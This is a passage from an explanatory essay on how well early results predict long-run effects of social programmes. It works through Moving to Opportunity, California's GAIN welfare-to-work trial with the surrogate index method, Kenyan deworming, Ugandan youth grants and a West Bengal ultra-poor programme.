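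Neighbourhood poverty may have been the most useful early measure. Within a year, the younger children who had moved with the low-poverty voucher were living in areas with a poverty rate 36 percentage points below the control group's. Over the rest of their childhood, the average reduction was 22 points, compared with 12 for those who used the ordinary voucher. The estimated earnings gain from the ordinary voucher was also about half as large, $1,723 against $3,477, though the smaller estimate is not statistically significant.

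But teenagers and parents who moved to the same better areas earned no more. Someone forecasting the results in 2000 from addresses alone would have needed to know that time spent in a better area mattered in childhood but not in adulthood. The best evidence for that came in 2015, from Chetty and Hendren's study of more than five million families who had moved around the country.

### Doubts about the result

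Researchers had already split the Moving to Opportunity data by city, race and sex before anyone reported this split by age. With so many splits, as with Perry's many outcomes, one striking result could be due to chance. Kling and colleagues gave the same warning when they saw hints that adults under 33 were starting to earn more in the fourth and fifth years. The later tax data showed no such growth in earnings for adults as a whole. The contrast between boys and girls is another reason for caution, because it was statistically strong at five years but did not appear in adult earnings.

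Chetty and colleagues replied that they had gone back to the data to test a specific prediction, taken from the study of five million families, that younger children would gain more. They also checked how often chance alone would produce findings like theirs. They reshuffled the lottery results 5,000 times, so that any effects were accidental, and each time searched 12 subgroups for effects on five outcomes: earnings, college attendance, college quality, marriage and neighbourhood poverty. Fewer than 1 per cent of the reshuffles produced a subgroup with results as strong as the real ones on all five.

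This is good evidence that young children benefited, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The gain of $1,624 could plausibly be anywhere from $300 to $2,900, and adjusting for small chance differences between the groups reduces it to $1,299. In a joint test across all the subgroups, the effects on household income and college attendance were significant, but the effect on individual earnings was not (p = 0.11). The effect on college attendance had mostly disappeared by age 21.

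### Later studies

Studies of other housing programmes have since found similar patterns, though none of those described here is a randomised trial. In Chicago, the city demolished some public housing blocks and gave the residents vouchers. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compared the displaced children with neighbours whose buildings were not demolished, and found that the displaced children were more likely to work and earned more as young adults. An earlier study of the demolitions, by Brian Jacob, had found no effect on schooling, so school results again did not predict the later gain.

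*The Long-Run Effects of America's Largest Residential Racial Desegregation Program* (2025) re-examines Gautreaux, the older Chicago scheme whose apparent success inspired Moving to Opportunity. Black children whose families the scheme placed in mainly white neighbourhoods had higher lifetime earnings and more wealth. Opportunity Insights' *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (2026) provides the best support so far for an exposure effect. It studies HOPE VI, a federal programme that redeveloped run-down public housing. Adults in the rebuilt housing earned no more, but each year that a child lived there raised the child's adult earnings by 2.8 per cent.

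Not all the long-run effects are good. Knight and Zhang (2024), in *Residential mobility and persistently depressed voting among disadvantaged adults*, matched the Moving to Opportunity families to voter records and found that the low-poverty voucher reduced voting among the adults for nearly two decades.

A newer trial in Washington State, Creating Moves to Opportunity, helps families move to areas where poor children have tended to do well, and it had large effects on where families lived after three years. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Miller and Verma (2026) have registered a follow-up of up to seven years that will cover housing, parents' earnings and children's school performance. If the older experiment is a guide, finding no effect on parents' earnings or children's school performance would reveal little about what the children will earn as adults. Whether the families with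 young children have stayed in the better areas would be more informative.

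## Job training for welfare recipients in California

In a job-training experiment in California, one county's programme looked far better than the others after three years, but its lead had gone by the ninth year. This is the opposite of Moving to Opportunity, which looked like a failure until its youngest participants grew up. Yet when economists used the California experiment to test a method of forecasting long-run effects from early data, the forecast was close to the actual effect.

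Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) began in 1986 and became California's official welfare-to-work programme in 1989. Adults on welfare had to register, except for single mothers with children under six. The law was a compromise between legislators who wanted recipients to find jobs at once and others who wanted them to improve their skills first, and it let each county choose its own balance between the two.

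Riverside County took a "work first" approach. Its staff ran job clubs, which taught people to write résumés and handle interviews, and urged them to take whatever work they could find. In a survey, 69 per cent of Riverside's case managers said they would advise a welfare mother to accept a low-paid job rather than wait for a better one, compared with 23 per cent in Alameda County. Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego counties put more of their registrants into basic education, English classes and vocational courses.

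From 1988 to 1990, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned registrants in six counties to either GAIN or a control group. The control group could look for other courses but could not join GAIN until mid-1993. *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2006) uses state employment records to follow single parents in the four urban counties for nine years.

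### Riverside loses its lead

The table shows GAIN's effect on the share of people who worked at some point in a year (in percentage points) and on yearly earnings (in 1999 dollars). Each figure is a three-year average.

| County | Work, years 1–3 | Work, years 4–6 | Work, years 7–9 | Earnings, years 1–3 | Earnings, years 4–6 | Earnings, years 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 13.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 | $1,416 | $1,162 | $411 |
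| San Diego | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 | $616 | $534 | $446 |
| Alameda | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 | $484 | $727 | $665 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | −$6 | $122 | $302 |

After three years, Riverside ranked first by a wide margin in effect on employment, and Los Angeles ranked last. In years 7 to 9, Los Angeles had the largest effect, and Riverside's was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The later ranking is uncertain because the 2.3-point gap between the two counties has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of about 2 points. None of the effects on earnings in the later years is statistically significant.

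By the table's figures, Riverside still had the largest total earnings gain over all nine years, at about $9,000 per person, compared with $5,600 in Alameda, $4,800 in San Diego and $1,300 in Los Angeles. A funder who cared about total earnings would therefore still have ranked Riverside first, but there was little reason for a funder to do so if they wanted people to be in steady work a decade later.

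Policymakers acted on the early results. MDRC's main reports covered three years. Riverside's programme won a Harvard award for innovation in government in 1996. California urged its other counties to copy Riverside, and Los Angeles had already reorganised its programme along those lines in 1995. According to *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000), the results also helped move many other states from skills training to work first. Riverside's approach also cost less per person, which must have added to its appeal.

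### Whether the counties were comparable

MDRC had warned that its experiment did not directly compare the two approaches. Each county's lottery assigned people either to that county's programme or to no programme, so the contrast between Riverside and Los Angeles also reflects every other difference between the two counties.

Those differences were large. Los Angeles at first registered only people who had been on welfare for three years in a row. About 98 per cent of its sample had been on welfare a year before the lottery, compared with 63 per cent in Riverside, and 81 per cent needed basic education, compared with 60 per cent in Riverside. Local job markets differed as well. California went into recession in 1990, but retail employment in Riverside grew by about 1 per cent a year throughout.

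Hotz and colleagues tried to remove these differences statistically. They estimated how effects varied with the share of participants in each county, and in each quarter's intake, who went into work-first activities. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, of how much more a purely work-first programme would raise yearly employment than a purely skills-based one.

| Year after the lottery | Adjusted for participants' backgrounds | Also adjusted for local job markets |
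|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | −6.3 |
| 6 | −5.1 | −19.5 |
| 7 | −15.1 | −31.8 |
| 8 | −12.6 | −30.6 |
| 9 | −17.8 | −32.4 |

No county ran a pure programme of either kind, so these figures overstate the differences between real programmes. Work-first activities made up about 60 per cent of the total in Riverside and 25 per cent in Los Angeles. For a gap of that size, the first column implies that work first was ahead by about 11 points in the first year and behind by about 6 in the ninth. The second column suggests that much of Riverside's early success came from its job market.

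A delayed advantage for skills training is plausible, since people in a classroom can't work full-time and benefit only after they finish. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Riverside's lead disappeared. The later advantage of skills training over work first is statistically significant for employment but not for earnings. Unmeasured differences between the counties could also bias the adjusted estimates.

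Hotz and colleagues checked this assumption on the control groups, who had received neither approach from GAIN and so should not have been affected by their county's mixture of the two. The mixture appeared to make a large difference before the adjustments for background, but no significant difference after them. However, the adjusted estimates for employment have standard errors of more than 20 points, so this check could easily have missed a serious bias.

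The later comparisons may also understate GAIN's effect, because control group members could enter the programme from mid-1993, three to four and a half years after joining the experiment. This would have happened if the programme helped them. Hotz and colleagues calculated that in most cases this could explain only part of the control groups' improvement, but they could not rule out that it explained all of the improvement in employment in Riverside. The distortion would have to be very large to do so, however. In years 7 to 9, 39 per cent of Riverside's participants worked in a given year. For the early effect of 13.6 percentage points to have survived in full, the control group's rate without GAIN would have had to be about 26 per cent. Its actual rate was 35 per cent in the first three years and 38 per cent in the last three.

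### Outcomes as a substitute for effects

The early GAIN results were effects measured against a control group. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a federal scheme with more than 600 training centres, officials judged centres without a control group, by how many trainees had jobs and what they were paid when they left and 13 weeks later. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) tested these measures using data from the National JTPA Study, a randomised trial at 16 centres.

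The researchers sorted the adults into 43 overlapping categories, such as people who had not finished high school or people at a particular centre. For each category, they calculated the effect of training on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether training had larger effects in the categories with better job figures.

For women, 15 of the 16 relationships between the measures and the effects were negative. Each extra dollar in hourly wages on leaving the programme was associated with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months. For men, the signs were mixed, and the most promising measure was the share in work 13 weeks after leaving. No measure explained more than 13 per cent of the differences in effects.

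These results justify little confidence in the job figures, but they don't show that good figures are a bad sign. Only one of the 32 relationships was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. The effects for single categories were also imprecise, so only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Six earlier studies of the same question reached broadly similar results. Four found little or no useful relationship, and one had mixed results. The sixth and most favourable studied a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Its participants were alike and all received the same training, so differences in their job figures may have reflected the training itself more closely.

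GAIN shows how judging programmes by their participants' outcomes can mislead. In the first three years, only 26 per cent of participants in Los Angeles worked in a given year, the lowest rate of the four counties. Los Angeles still had the lowest rate in years 7 to 9, even though its programme then had the largest effect on employment. The county had registered people who were unlikely to find work with or without help, and a rating based on outcomes would have penalised it for registering them.

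### How a surrogate index works

A better forecast would start from early effects and adjust for how much early success usually carries over into later life. *The Surrogate Index*, finalized in 2025, presents a method for doing this. Guido Imbens, one of the economists who traced the GAIN participants, co-wrote the paper.

The method needs two datasets. The first comes from a trial that is too recent to have late outcomes, and records each person's background, whether they received the programme, and their early outcomes. The second covers other people and records their background and both their early and late outcomes. It need not show who took part in any programme.

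The forecaster first uses the second set to estimate

index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

where *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early outcomes and *X* the background measured before the programme. The expression means the average late outcome among people with a given set of early outcomes and a given background. The forecaster then calculates this index for everyone in the trial and subtracts:

long-run effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

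Suppose the late outcome is the share of the next nine years that a person spends in work. With invented coefficients, and leaving out background, the older records might give

index = 0.10 + 0.40 × share of first six quarters in work + 0.05 × quarterly earnings in thousands of dollars

In a new trial, the control group works in 30 per cent of the first six quarters and earns $600 a quarter on average. The treatment group works in 42 per cent of those quarters and earns $1,000 a quarter.

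| | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 1.0 | 0.318 |
| Control group | 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.250 |
| Forecast effect | | 0.068 |

The forecast is a gain of 6.8 percentage points over nine years. Assuming that the early employment effect would last would have given a forecast of 12 points.

The forecast is right, apart from chance errors, if three assumptions hold. The first is random assignment, or some other guarantee that the treatment and control groups were alike to begin with.

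The second assumption is surrogacy. Among people with the same background and early outcomes, those who received the programme must have the same late outcomes, on average, as those who did not. This assumption fails if the programme also affects late outcomes directly, rather than only through early outcomes. For example, if participants took jobs that left them no time for a course they would otherwise have attended, and missing it cut their later employment by 3 points, the true effect in the example would be 3.8 points.

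An unmeasured trait, such as motivation, can also bias the surrogate index. People who work early also tend to work later, partly because some of them are more motivated. A programme that pushes unmotivated people into early jobs may not make them more motivated, in which case the index would overestimate its long-run effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for this bias.

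The third assumption is comparability: a given early record must predict the same late outcome in the trial as in the older data. If early jobs in the trial's county were mostly seasonal, the coefficient there might be 0.20 instead of 0.40, and the true effect would then be 4.4 points.

Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible because together they capture more of the ways a programme might work. *The Surrogate Index* gives the example of online advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people uninterested in buying. Adding the time each visitor spends on the seller's site would reduce the prediction error.

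### The test in Riverside

The test of the method used Riverside as the new trial, with its late outcomes hidden. The older records covered 13,725 people in the other three counties and left out who had been in GAIN. The late outcome was the share of all 36 quarters in which a person worked, and GAIN had in fact raised it by 6.4 percentage points.

The table compares the index with a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue. Both are in percentage points.

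| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index's employment forecast was off by 0.3 points and the naive forecast by 5.3. For earnings, the index forecast a gain of $239 a quarter and the naive forecast was $327, while the actual gain was $249. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, but the choice matters little because the employment forecast hardly changed between six and 24 quarters of data.

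The index estimate also had a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the effect measured directly over nine years. People lose jobs, fall ill or move for reasons unrelated to the programme, and these events add noise to their actual records. The index replaces each record with a prediction, which leaves out most of that noise. But the standard error measures only chance variation and does not include error from a false assumption.

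The test was easier than a real forecast, partly because the nine-year average includes the early quarters, whose effects were already known. The first six quarters had an average effect of 11.7 points and supplied about 30 per cent of the total effect. For the remaining 30 quarters, the figures imply a forecast of about 5.0 points and an actual effect of about 5.3, so the index still predicted the later average effect well.

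The other advantage, which is harder to discount, is that the records from the other counties covered the same nine years as Riverside's, including the same recession and recovery. A real forecaster in 1991 would have had to use completed nine-year records of people who were on welfare around 1980, in a different economy.

Because the late outcomes are known, the assumptions can also be checked. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed. Participants' employment rate over the nine years was 5.2 percentage points higher than that of control-group members with the same early record and background. With six quarters, the gap fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) used the GAIN data to forecast effects for different kinds of people, and its errors also fell as it included more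 quarters.

Comparability failed even with six quarters of early records. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background. The forecast of the program's effect could still be accurate, because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers employment equally in the treatment and control groups and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A gap that varied with people's early records would have distorted the forecast more.

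### Why a good forecast and a lost lead are compatible

The forecast and the ranking concern different outcomes. Riverside's effect on the share of quarters worked was about 11 percentage points in years 1 to 3, 6 points in years 4 to 6 and 2 points in years 7 to 9. The index forecast the average effect over all nine years, which was a little over 6 points, but Riverside lost its lead only in years 7 to 9.

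Policymakers who copied Riverside treated its early effect as a guide to its long-run value. The index instead allowed for fadeout, because it weighted early employment by how well it predicted later employment in the other counties' records. In those records, many people who worked early did not stay employed, and many who did not work early found jobs later.

The index might still have missed the late effect in Los Angeles. If a course raises employment only after several years, early job records may show little sign of that effect, in which case surrogacy fails. *The Surrogate Index* states that a single index accurately predicted how effects differed between the counties, though the paper's tables of estimates cover only Riverside. Even a correct ranking of the counties by their nine-year average effects would have put Riverside first, because its early gains were so large.

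Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, set a harder test by using GAIN to forecast employment in the ninth year alone. Assuming that the ninth-year effect would equal the average effect over the first eight years gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the true effect. An index of early outcomes came closer, and it improved with eight years of early data instead of four and with earnings and welfare receipt added to employment. Eight years is a long time to wait for a forecast of the ninth, and the GAIN results don't show that six quarters would be enough.

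### When an assumption fails

Before the late outcomes arrive, the data cannot show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, so estimates of the long-run effect depend heavily on assuming them. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data from Riverside are compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

A forecaster can narrow such a range by assuming a limit on how badly surrogacy fails. In the invented example, if the direct effect is at most 3 points in either direction, the true effect is between 3.8 and 9.8 points. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) develop a more general version in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*. They still assume comparability but allow the programme and the late outcome to be related among people with the same early outcomes. If the forecaster knows the form of that relationship, a reweighted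 index gives the correct effect. Otherwise the method gives a range of possible effects. The researchers applied it to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan and concluded that sensitivity checks are important.

Later help can also distort the index. Suppose people in the older records who found work early were then more likely to receive further training, which kept them in work. The index would count the benefit of that training as an effect of the early job. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), by Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues, removes the effect of such later help, so the forecast describes what the new programme would achieve without it. That is the right forecast for a funder who expects no follow-up, but it leaves out part of the benefit if the new participants will receive similar help because of the programme.

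Poor measurement usually makes the forecast too small. Lal and colleagues consider a programme that works entirely through one hidden trait, such as attachment to work, which researchers observe only through *k* equally noisy measures. With a very large set of older records, the share of the true effect that the index recovers is

*k* × *s*² / (*k* × *s*² + *e*²)

where *s*² is the variance of the trait and *e*² the variance of the noise in each measure. If the two variances are equal, one measure recovers half the effect, four recover 80 per cent and nine recover 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the errors in the measures are unrelated. Nine questions that share the same flaw would help much less.

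In the worst case, the forecast has the wrong sign. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulated an "antagonistic" surrogate, for which the index gave an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was 0.41. The index's confidence intervals never included the true effect.

*The Surrogate Index* proposes a public library of indices that have matched the long-run results of trials, so that forecasters don't have to accept the assumptions without evidence. Riverside's index would be one entry. But as *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out, an accurate forecast in one trial does not imply that similar forecasts will be accurate in others, so the library would need many trials of the same kind of programme.

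## Deworming in Kenya and cash grants in Uganda

In California, GAIN's early effects shrank as more of the control group found work. Something similar happened with cash grants to young adults in Uganda. People offered a grant earned far more than the control group after four years, but not after nine. In Kenya, a school deworming programme did not improve test scores at first, but the treated pupils seem to have been better off as adults. Forecasts based on these early results would have overestimated the long-run benefits of the grants and underestimated those of deworming.

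### Seventy-five schools in Kenya

Intestinal worms infect about one in five people worldwide and can leave children weak, anaemic and short for their age. Deworming drugs are safe and cost less than a dollar per child a year, far less than testing. The World Health Organization therefore recommends treating all schoolchildren, without testing them, wherever more than 20 per cent of people are infected.

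In 1998 a charity began deworming schoolchildren in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial and its long-run results. The trial covered 75 primary schools with more than 32,000 pupils, over 90 per cent of whom had worms. The charity could not afford to start everywhere at once, so the researchers divided the schools into three groups of 25. The first group received free drugs and health lessons from 1998, the second from 1999 and the third from 2001. Pupils in the first two groups, the treatment group, were due an average of 2.4 more years of deworming than those in the third.

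The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer evaluated the programme and published the early results in 2004. Absenteeism had fallen by a quarter over the first two years, but exam results had not improved. Infections had also fallen among untreated children in the same schools and in schools nearby, presumably because there were fewer worms to catch.

School attendance predicted the later effects better than exam scores did. A forecast based only on exam scores would have shown no gain in wages. *Deworming and Development* (2009) instead used the usual return to education in Kenya to forecast that deworming would raise a child's lifetime wages by more than $30 in present value, over 100 times its cost.

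### The pupils as adults

Researchers interviewed a sample of the former pupils about 10, 15 and 20 years after the programme began, and in the last round they reached 84 per cent of those still alive. At ten years, the treatment group had 0.3 years more schooling and higher test scores, and those with wage jobs earned about 20 per cent more. The wage comparison left out everyone without a wage job, including many who were still studying.

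The later rounds covered all kinds of work and also measured household spending. The table shows yearly effects in 2017 dollars, adjusted for Kenyan prices. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Years after 1998 | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption per person | 15 and 20 | +$305 (14%) | −$7 to $617 |
| Household consumption per person | 20 only | +$199 (10%) | −$56 to $454 |
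| Own earnings | 10, 15 and 20 | +$80 (6.5%) | −$69 to $229 |
| Household earnings per person | 20 only | +$239 (18%) | −$14 to $492 |

Every range includes zero, though two only just do. The estimates all have the same sign, but they come from overlapping groups of people, so they aren't independent. The effect on a person's own earnings hardly changed between rounds ($87, $83 and $85), so once the pupils had grown up, earlier estimates predicted later ones well.

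Other features of the trial could have made the effects look too small. The third group of schools also received the drugs, but later, and some of its pupils had already benefited from treated schools nearby.

The results are much stronger for pupils who were over 12 in 1998. Their consumption rose by $886, or 46 per cent, and their own earnings by $258, while the estimates for younger pupils were negative and not statistically significant. A gain of 46 per cent from two or three extra years of pills is hard to believe, and the researchers had not expected it. They had seen larger gains among older pupils at ten years, but attributed this to younger pupils still being in school and predicted in their registered plan that the gap would mostly close. The effect may be larger for older pupils because many of those in the third group left primary school before the drugs arrived and so were never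 treated.

Men's consumption rose by $513 and women's by only $89, though this difference could be due to chance. It is still surprising, because deworming had improved women's schooling, test scores and health more than men's. A forecast based on schooling would have predicted a larger gain for women. Hamory and colleagues suggest that schooling may not be enough where women have few chances to earn. The women in the sample spent about three times as many hours on housework as the men.

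### The dispute over deworming

In 2015 two teams of epidemiologists, led by Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey, published re-analyses of the original data, starting a dispute known as the "worm wars". Aiken's team found errors in the calculation of benefits to neighbouring schools. Correcting them removed the apparent benefit to the more distant schools, but attendance in the treated schools had still improved. Davey's team found much weaker evidence for better attendance when they analysed each year separately. Miguel and Kremer replied that splitting the data this way discards information and makes a real effect harder to detect.

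Both sides agreed that exam results had not improved. The dispute was about attendance and infections in 1998 and 1999, so it does not settle whether the adult gains are real. But the adult results rely on the same 75 schools, which the researchers assigned to groups by taking every third school from a list instead of drawing lots.

Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, two organisations that pool medical and social research, reviewed other trials and found that mass deworming had no average effect on nutrition or education. If deworming does so little for children's health, it seems implausible that it would raise their consumption as adults by 14 per cent.

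The reviews and their critics disagree less than this suggests. According to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the latest Cochrane review estimates an average weight gain of 0.11 kg, with a range from −0.01 to 0.24. A rival review, with Kremer and Miguel among its authors, estimates a similar gain of 0.13 kg, but its range, from 0.03 to 0.24, excludes zero.

Kremer, Miguel and their co-authors also argue that averaging over all children understates the benefit to those with worms. In *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* (2017), they divided each trial's effect by the share of children infected and got an average gain of 0.30 kg per infected child. In the trials that reported severity, only 2 to 16 per cent of people had moderate or severe infections, compared with more than a third in Busia. A larger effect in Busia is therefore plausible, but the Kenyan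 results may not apply to places with fewer worms, especially since floods in 1997 and 1998 probably made infections in Busia worse than usual.

*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (2015) lists two other studies that give some support for long-run benefits from deworming. In one, children who were infants in the Kenyan communities, too young for the drugs but exposed to fewer worms, scored 0.2 to 0.3 SD higher on cognitive tests ten years later. In the other, a Ugandan trial, children with more years of deworming scored 0.2 to 0.4 SD higher in literacy and numeracy after seven or eight years. A study of hookworm eradication in the American South in the 1910s also reported large gains in adult income, but a re-analysis by David Roodman reached different conclusions.

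### Betting on a late effect

Despite these doubts, some donors pay for deworming. Bernard said in a talk that GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, backed deworming mostly because of the Kenyan trial. The case for deworming rests on its low cost. Hamory and colleagues calculate that an earnings gain of $7.99 a year, from the tenth year to the twenty-fifth, would give a yearly return of 10 per cent on the money spent. They estimate that deworming raised earnings by ten times that amount.

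A funder therefore doesn't need to be confident that the effect is real. If the true gain were either $80 a year or nothing, a one-in-ten chance of the $80 would give an expected return of about 10 per cent. Where worms do a fifth as much harm, the gain would be $16, and the chance would have to be one in two to give the same return. A trial is unlikely to show whether such small effects are real because, as *Deworming and Development* points out, it might have to be prohibitively large and long.

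This reasoning is sound as long as the chance of a real effect is not tiny. But donors noticed deworming partly because its long-run results were striking, so the estimate may well be too high. A funder should use a figure well below $80, and the case for deworming then depends more on how common worms are where the drugs are given.

### Uganda's grants

In 2008, the Ugandan government's Youth Opportunities Program gave grants to poor young adults in the north, which was recovering from an insurgency. They applied in groups of about 22 with a plan for learning and starting a trade, such as carpentry, tailoring or hairdressing. A lottery awarded grants to 265 of the 535 eligible groups. The average grant was $382 per person, roughly a year's income, and nobody checked how the groups spent it.

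The idea behind the grants was that poor people could earn much more with tools and training but could not borrow the money to pay for them. The early results fitted this well. Four years later, people in the groups chosen for grants earned 38 per cent more than the control group and consumed 10 per cent more.

*The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) then reported the results after nine years. The control group had caught up in employment, earnings and consumption. The people offered grants still owned more durable goods and were still more likely to work in a skilled trade, but the grants had made little difference to their families' health or education. The gains faded faster in Ethiopia, where grants of $300 with some business advice raised incomes by a third in the first year but by very little after five years.

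The table shows the effect on monthly earnings in Uganda, including results from the twelve-year survey discussed below. The figures are converted from shillings at the 2008 exchange rate.

| Years after the grant | Effect on monthly earnings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$8.40 | $3.80 to $13.00 |
| 4 | +$10.60 | $5.00 to $16.10 |
| 9 | +$2.40 | −$7.30 to $12.10 |
| 12 | +$7.00 | −$0.90 to $14.90 |

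The gap closed because the control group's earnings kept growing. Suppose a young man needs $380 for tools and training to raise his earnings from $28 a month to $39. A grant lets him start at once, whereas without one he may save for years or wait for the local economy to offer something better, and reach $39 only by the ninth year. The grant brings the gain forward but doesn't make him permanently richer. In northern Uganda, years of peace and growth seem to have given the control group such opportunities, often outside the skilled trades that the programme supported.

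### What the four-year result was worth

A grant whose effect fades can still be worth its cost. The total gain depends on what happens after year four, so the next table adds up the extra earnings per person under three assumptions. In all three, the monthly gain starts at zero in 2008 and follows straight lines through the published estimates at two and four years. After that, it either shrinks to zero by year nine, follows the later survey estimates, or stays at $10.60.

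| After year 4, the gain | Total by year 9 | Total by year 12 | Total by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes by year 9 | $650 | $650 | $650 |
| Follows the later surveys | $720 | $890 | not known |
| Lasts | $960 | $1,340 | $3,620 |

If the gap closed completely by year nine, a forecast that the four-year gain would last would have overstated the total gain over those nine years by about 50 per cent. Over thirty years, the forecast would be more than five times too high. Most of the error comes from years that no survey had yet covered.

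Discounting reduces the difference, because it gives less weight to distant years. At 10 per cent a year, the rate in the deworming calculation, the thirty-year totals fall to about $450 if the gap closes and $1,090 if the gain lasts. Both exceed the $382 grant, so the programme looks worthwhile on either assumption, though only narrowly on the first. These figures don't account for the cost of running the programme or any extra hours people worked.

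### A gain that may have come back

In 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, researchers interviewed the participants again. Fiala, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Timing matters*, found that the grants had raised employment and income among men but not among women, and had no effect on whether households had enough to eat. The treatment group's average income was 22 per cent higher than the control group's (p = 0.08). Both groups had lost income since 2017, but the treatment group had lost less.

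One explanation is that the grants had left men with skills that gave them an advantage again once the control group's other work became scarce. Men in the treatment group were still more likely to be in skilled trades, and they worked longer hours. Uganda's lockdown hit trades harder than farming, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the strict lockdown had ended in May and the interviews began in July.

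The effect may also never have gone away. The nine-year estimate was so imprecise that its range includes the full four-year gain, and Fiala and colleagues could not reject that the nine-year and twelve-year effects were equal. A steady gain of about $5 a month, half the four-year gain, would fit both surveys. So there is stronger evidence that the gain shrank after year four than that it vanished and returned.

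### Livestock and support in West Bengal

J-PAL concludes from such trials that the effects of cash tend to fade, while those of programmes that build skills and health tend to last. The West Bengal scheme mentioned earlier is an important exception among transfers. It began with gifts of livestock, and its effects grew for years. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021) followed it for a decade in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*.

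From 2007, the charity Bandhan looked for the poorest households in 120 hamlets and found 978 that met its criteria. A lottery selected 514 of them. Bandhan offered each a productive asset, such as two cows, four goats or stock for a small shop, along with a weekly allowance for 30 to 40 weeks, access to savings and weekly staff visits for training and advice. All of this ended within 18 months. Only 266 households accepted, and most of them chose animals. The averages below include all 514.

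The amounts are in 2018 dollars, adjusted for Indian prices.

| Time after the transfer | Daily consumption per person: control | Offered the programme | Monthly household income: control | Offered the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $1.80 | $2.00 | $144 | $170 |
| 3 years | $2.20 | $2.50 | $271 | $313 |
| 7 years | $2.40 | $3.10 | $412 | $617 |
| 10 years | $2.90 | $3.53 | $497 | $680 |

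The income gap was $26 a month at 18 months and $183 at ten years. A forecast that the gap would stay at $26 would have been a seventh of the actual ten-year figure. Part of the growth reflects rising incomes in general, but the gap also doubled as a share of the control group's income, from 18 to 37 per cent.

The source of the extra income changed over time. At 18 months, it came mainly from the animals. By the third year, households had built on these gains by starting small businesses, and by the seventh year these businesses earned nearly twice as much as the control group's. Wages then became important, almost entirely because family members had moved away for work. By the tenth year, the effect on the businesses had shrunk, but the effect on the money migrants sent home had more than doubled since the seventh.

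The programme had no effect on wages at 18 months or three years, so early wage data would not have predicted that wages would become a main source of the gain. Later, measures of wealth would have been misleading, because the programme's effect on assets fell from 0.8 to 0.35 SD between the seventh and tenth years while its effect on consumption hardly changed. Assets fell as households moved out of livestock and business and into paid work.

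Control groups grew richer in both West Bengal and Uganda, so this does not by itself make an effect disappear. In Uganda, new opportunities for paid work let the control group catch up, whereas in West Bengal the households offered the programme made better use of such opportunities. Migrants from these households went to more distant cities and stayed longer, perhaps because their families could pay for the journey or had become more confident.

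Another possible reason is a poverty trap, in which households below some level of wealth slide back while those above it keep advancing. A large enough gift could then have a permanent effect. Research on a similar programme in Bangladesh found this pattern, but Bouguen and colleagues note that other very large transfers, including a land lottery in nineteenth-century Georgia, showed no sign of it. Banerjee and colleagues are also cautious about this explanation, because the control households in West Bengal were escaping extreme poverty without help.

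The Indian programme served poorer people than the Ugandan one did, gave them an asset instead of cash, and supported them for months while they learned to use it. No trial described here varied these features separately, so a funder can't tell which of them a new programme would need to copy.

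## Medicines approved on early measures

The trials in Uganda and West Bengal measured income both early and late. Drug trials often measure surrogates instead, such as blood sugar, heart rhythm or tumour size, which are further removed from what patients want, a longer or better life. Medicine has used surrogates for longer than any other field, and some later trials sharply contradicted the conclusions drawn from them.

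### Heart rhythm drugs

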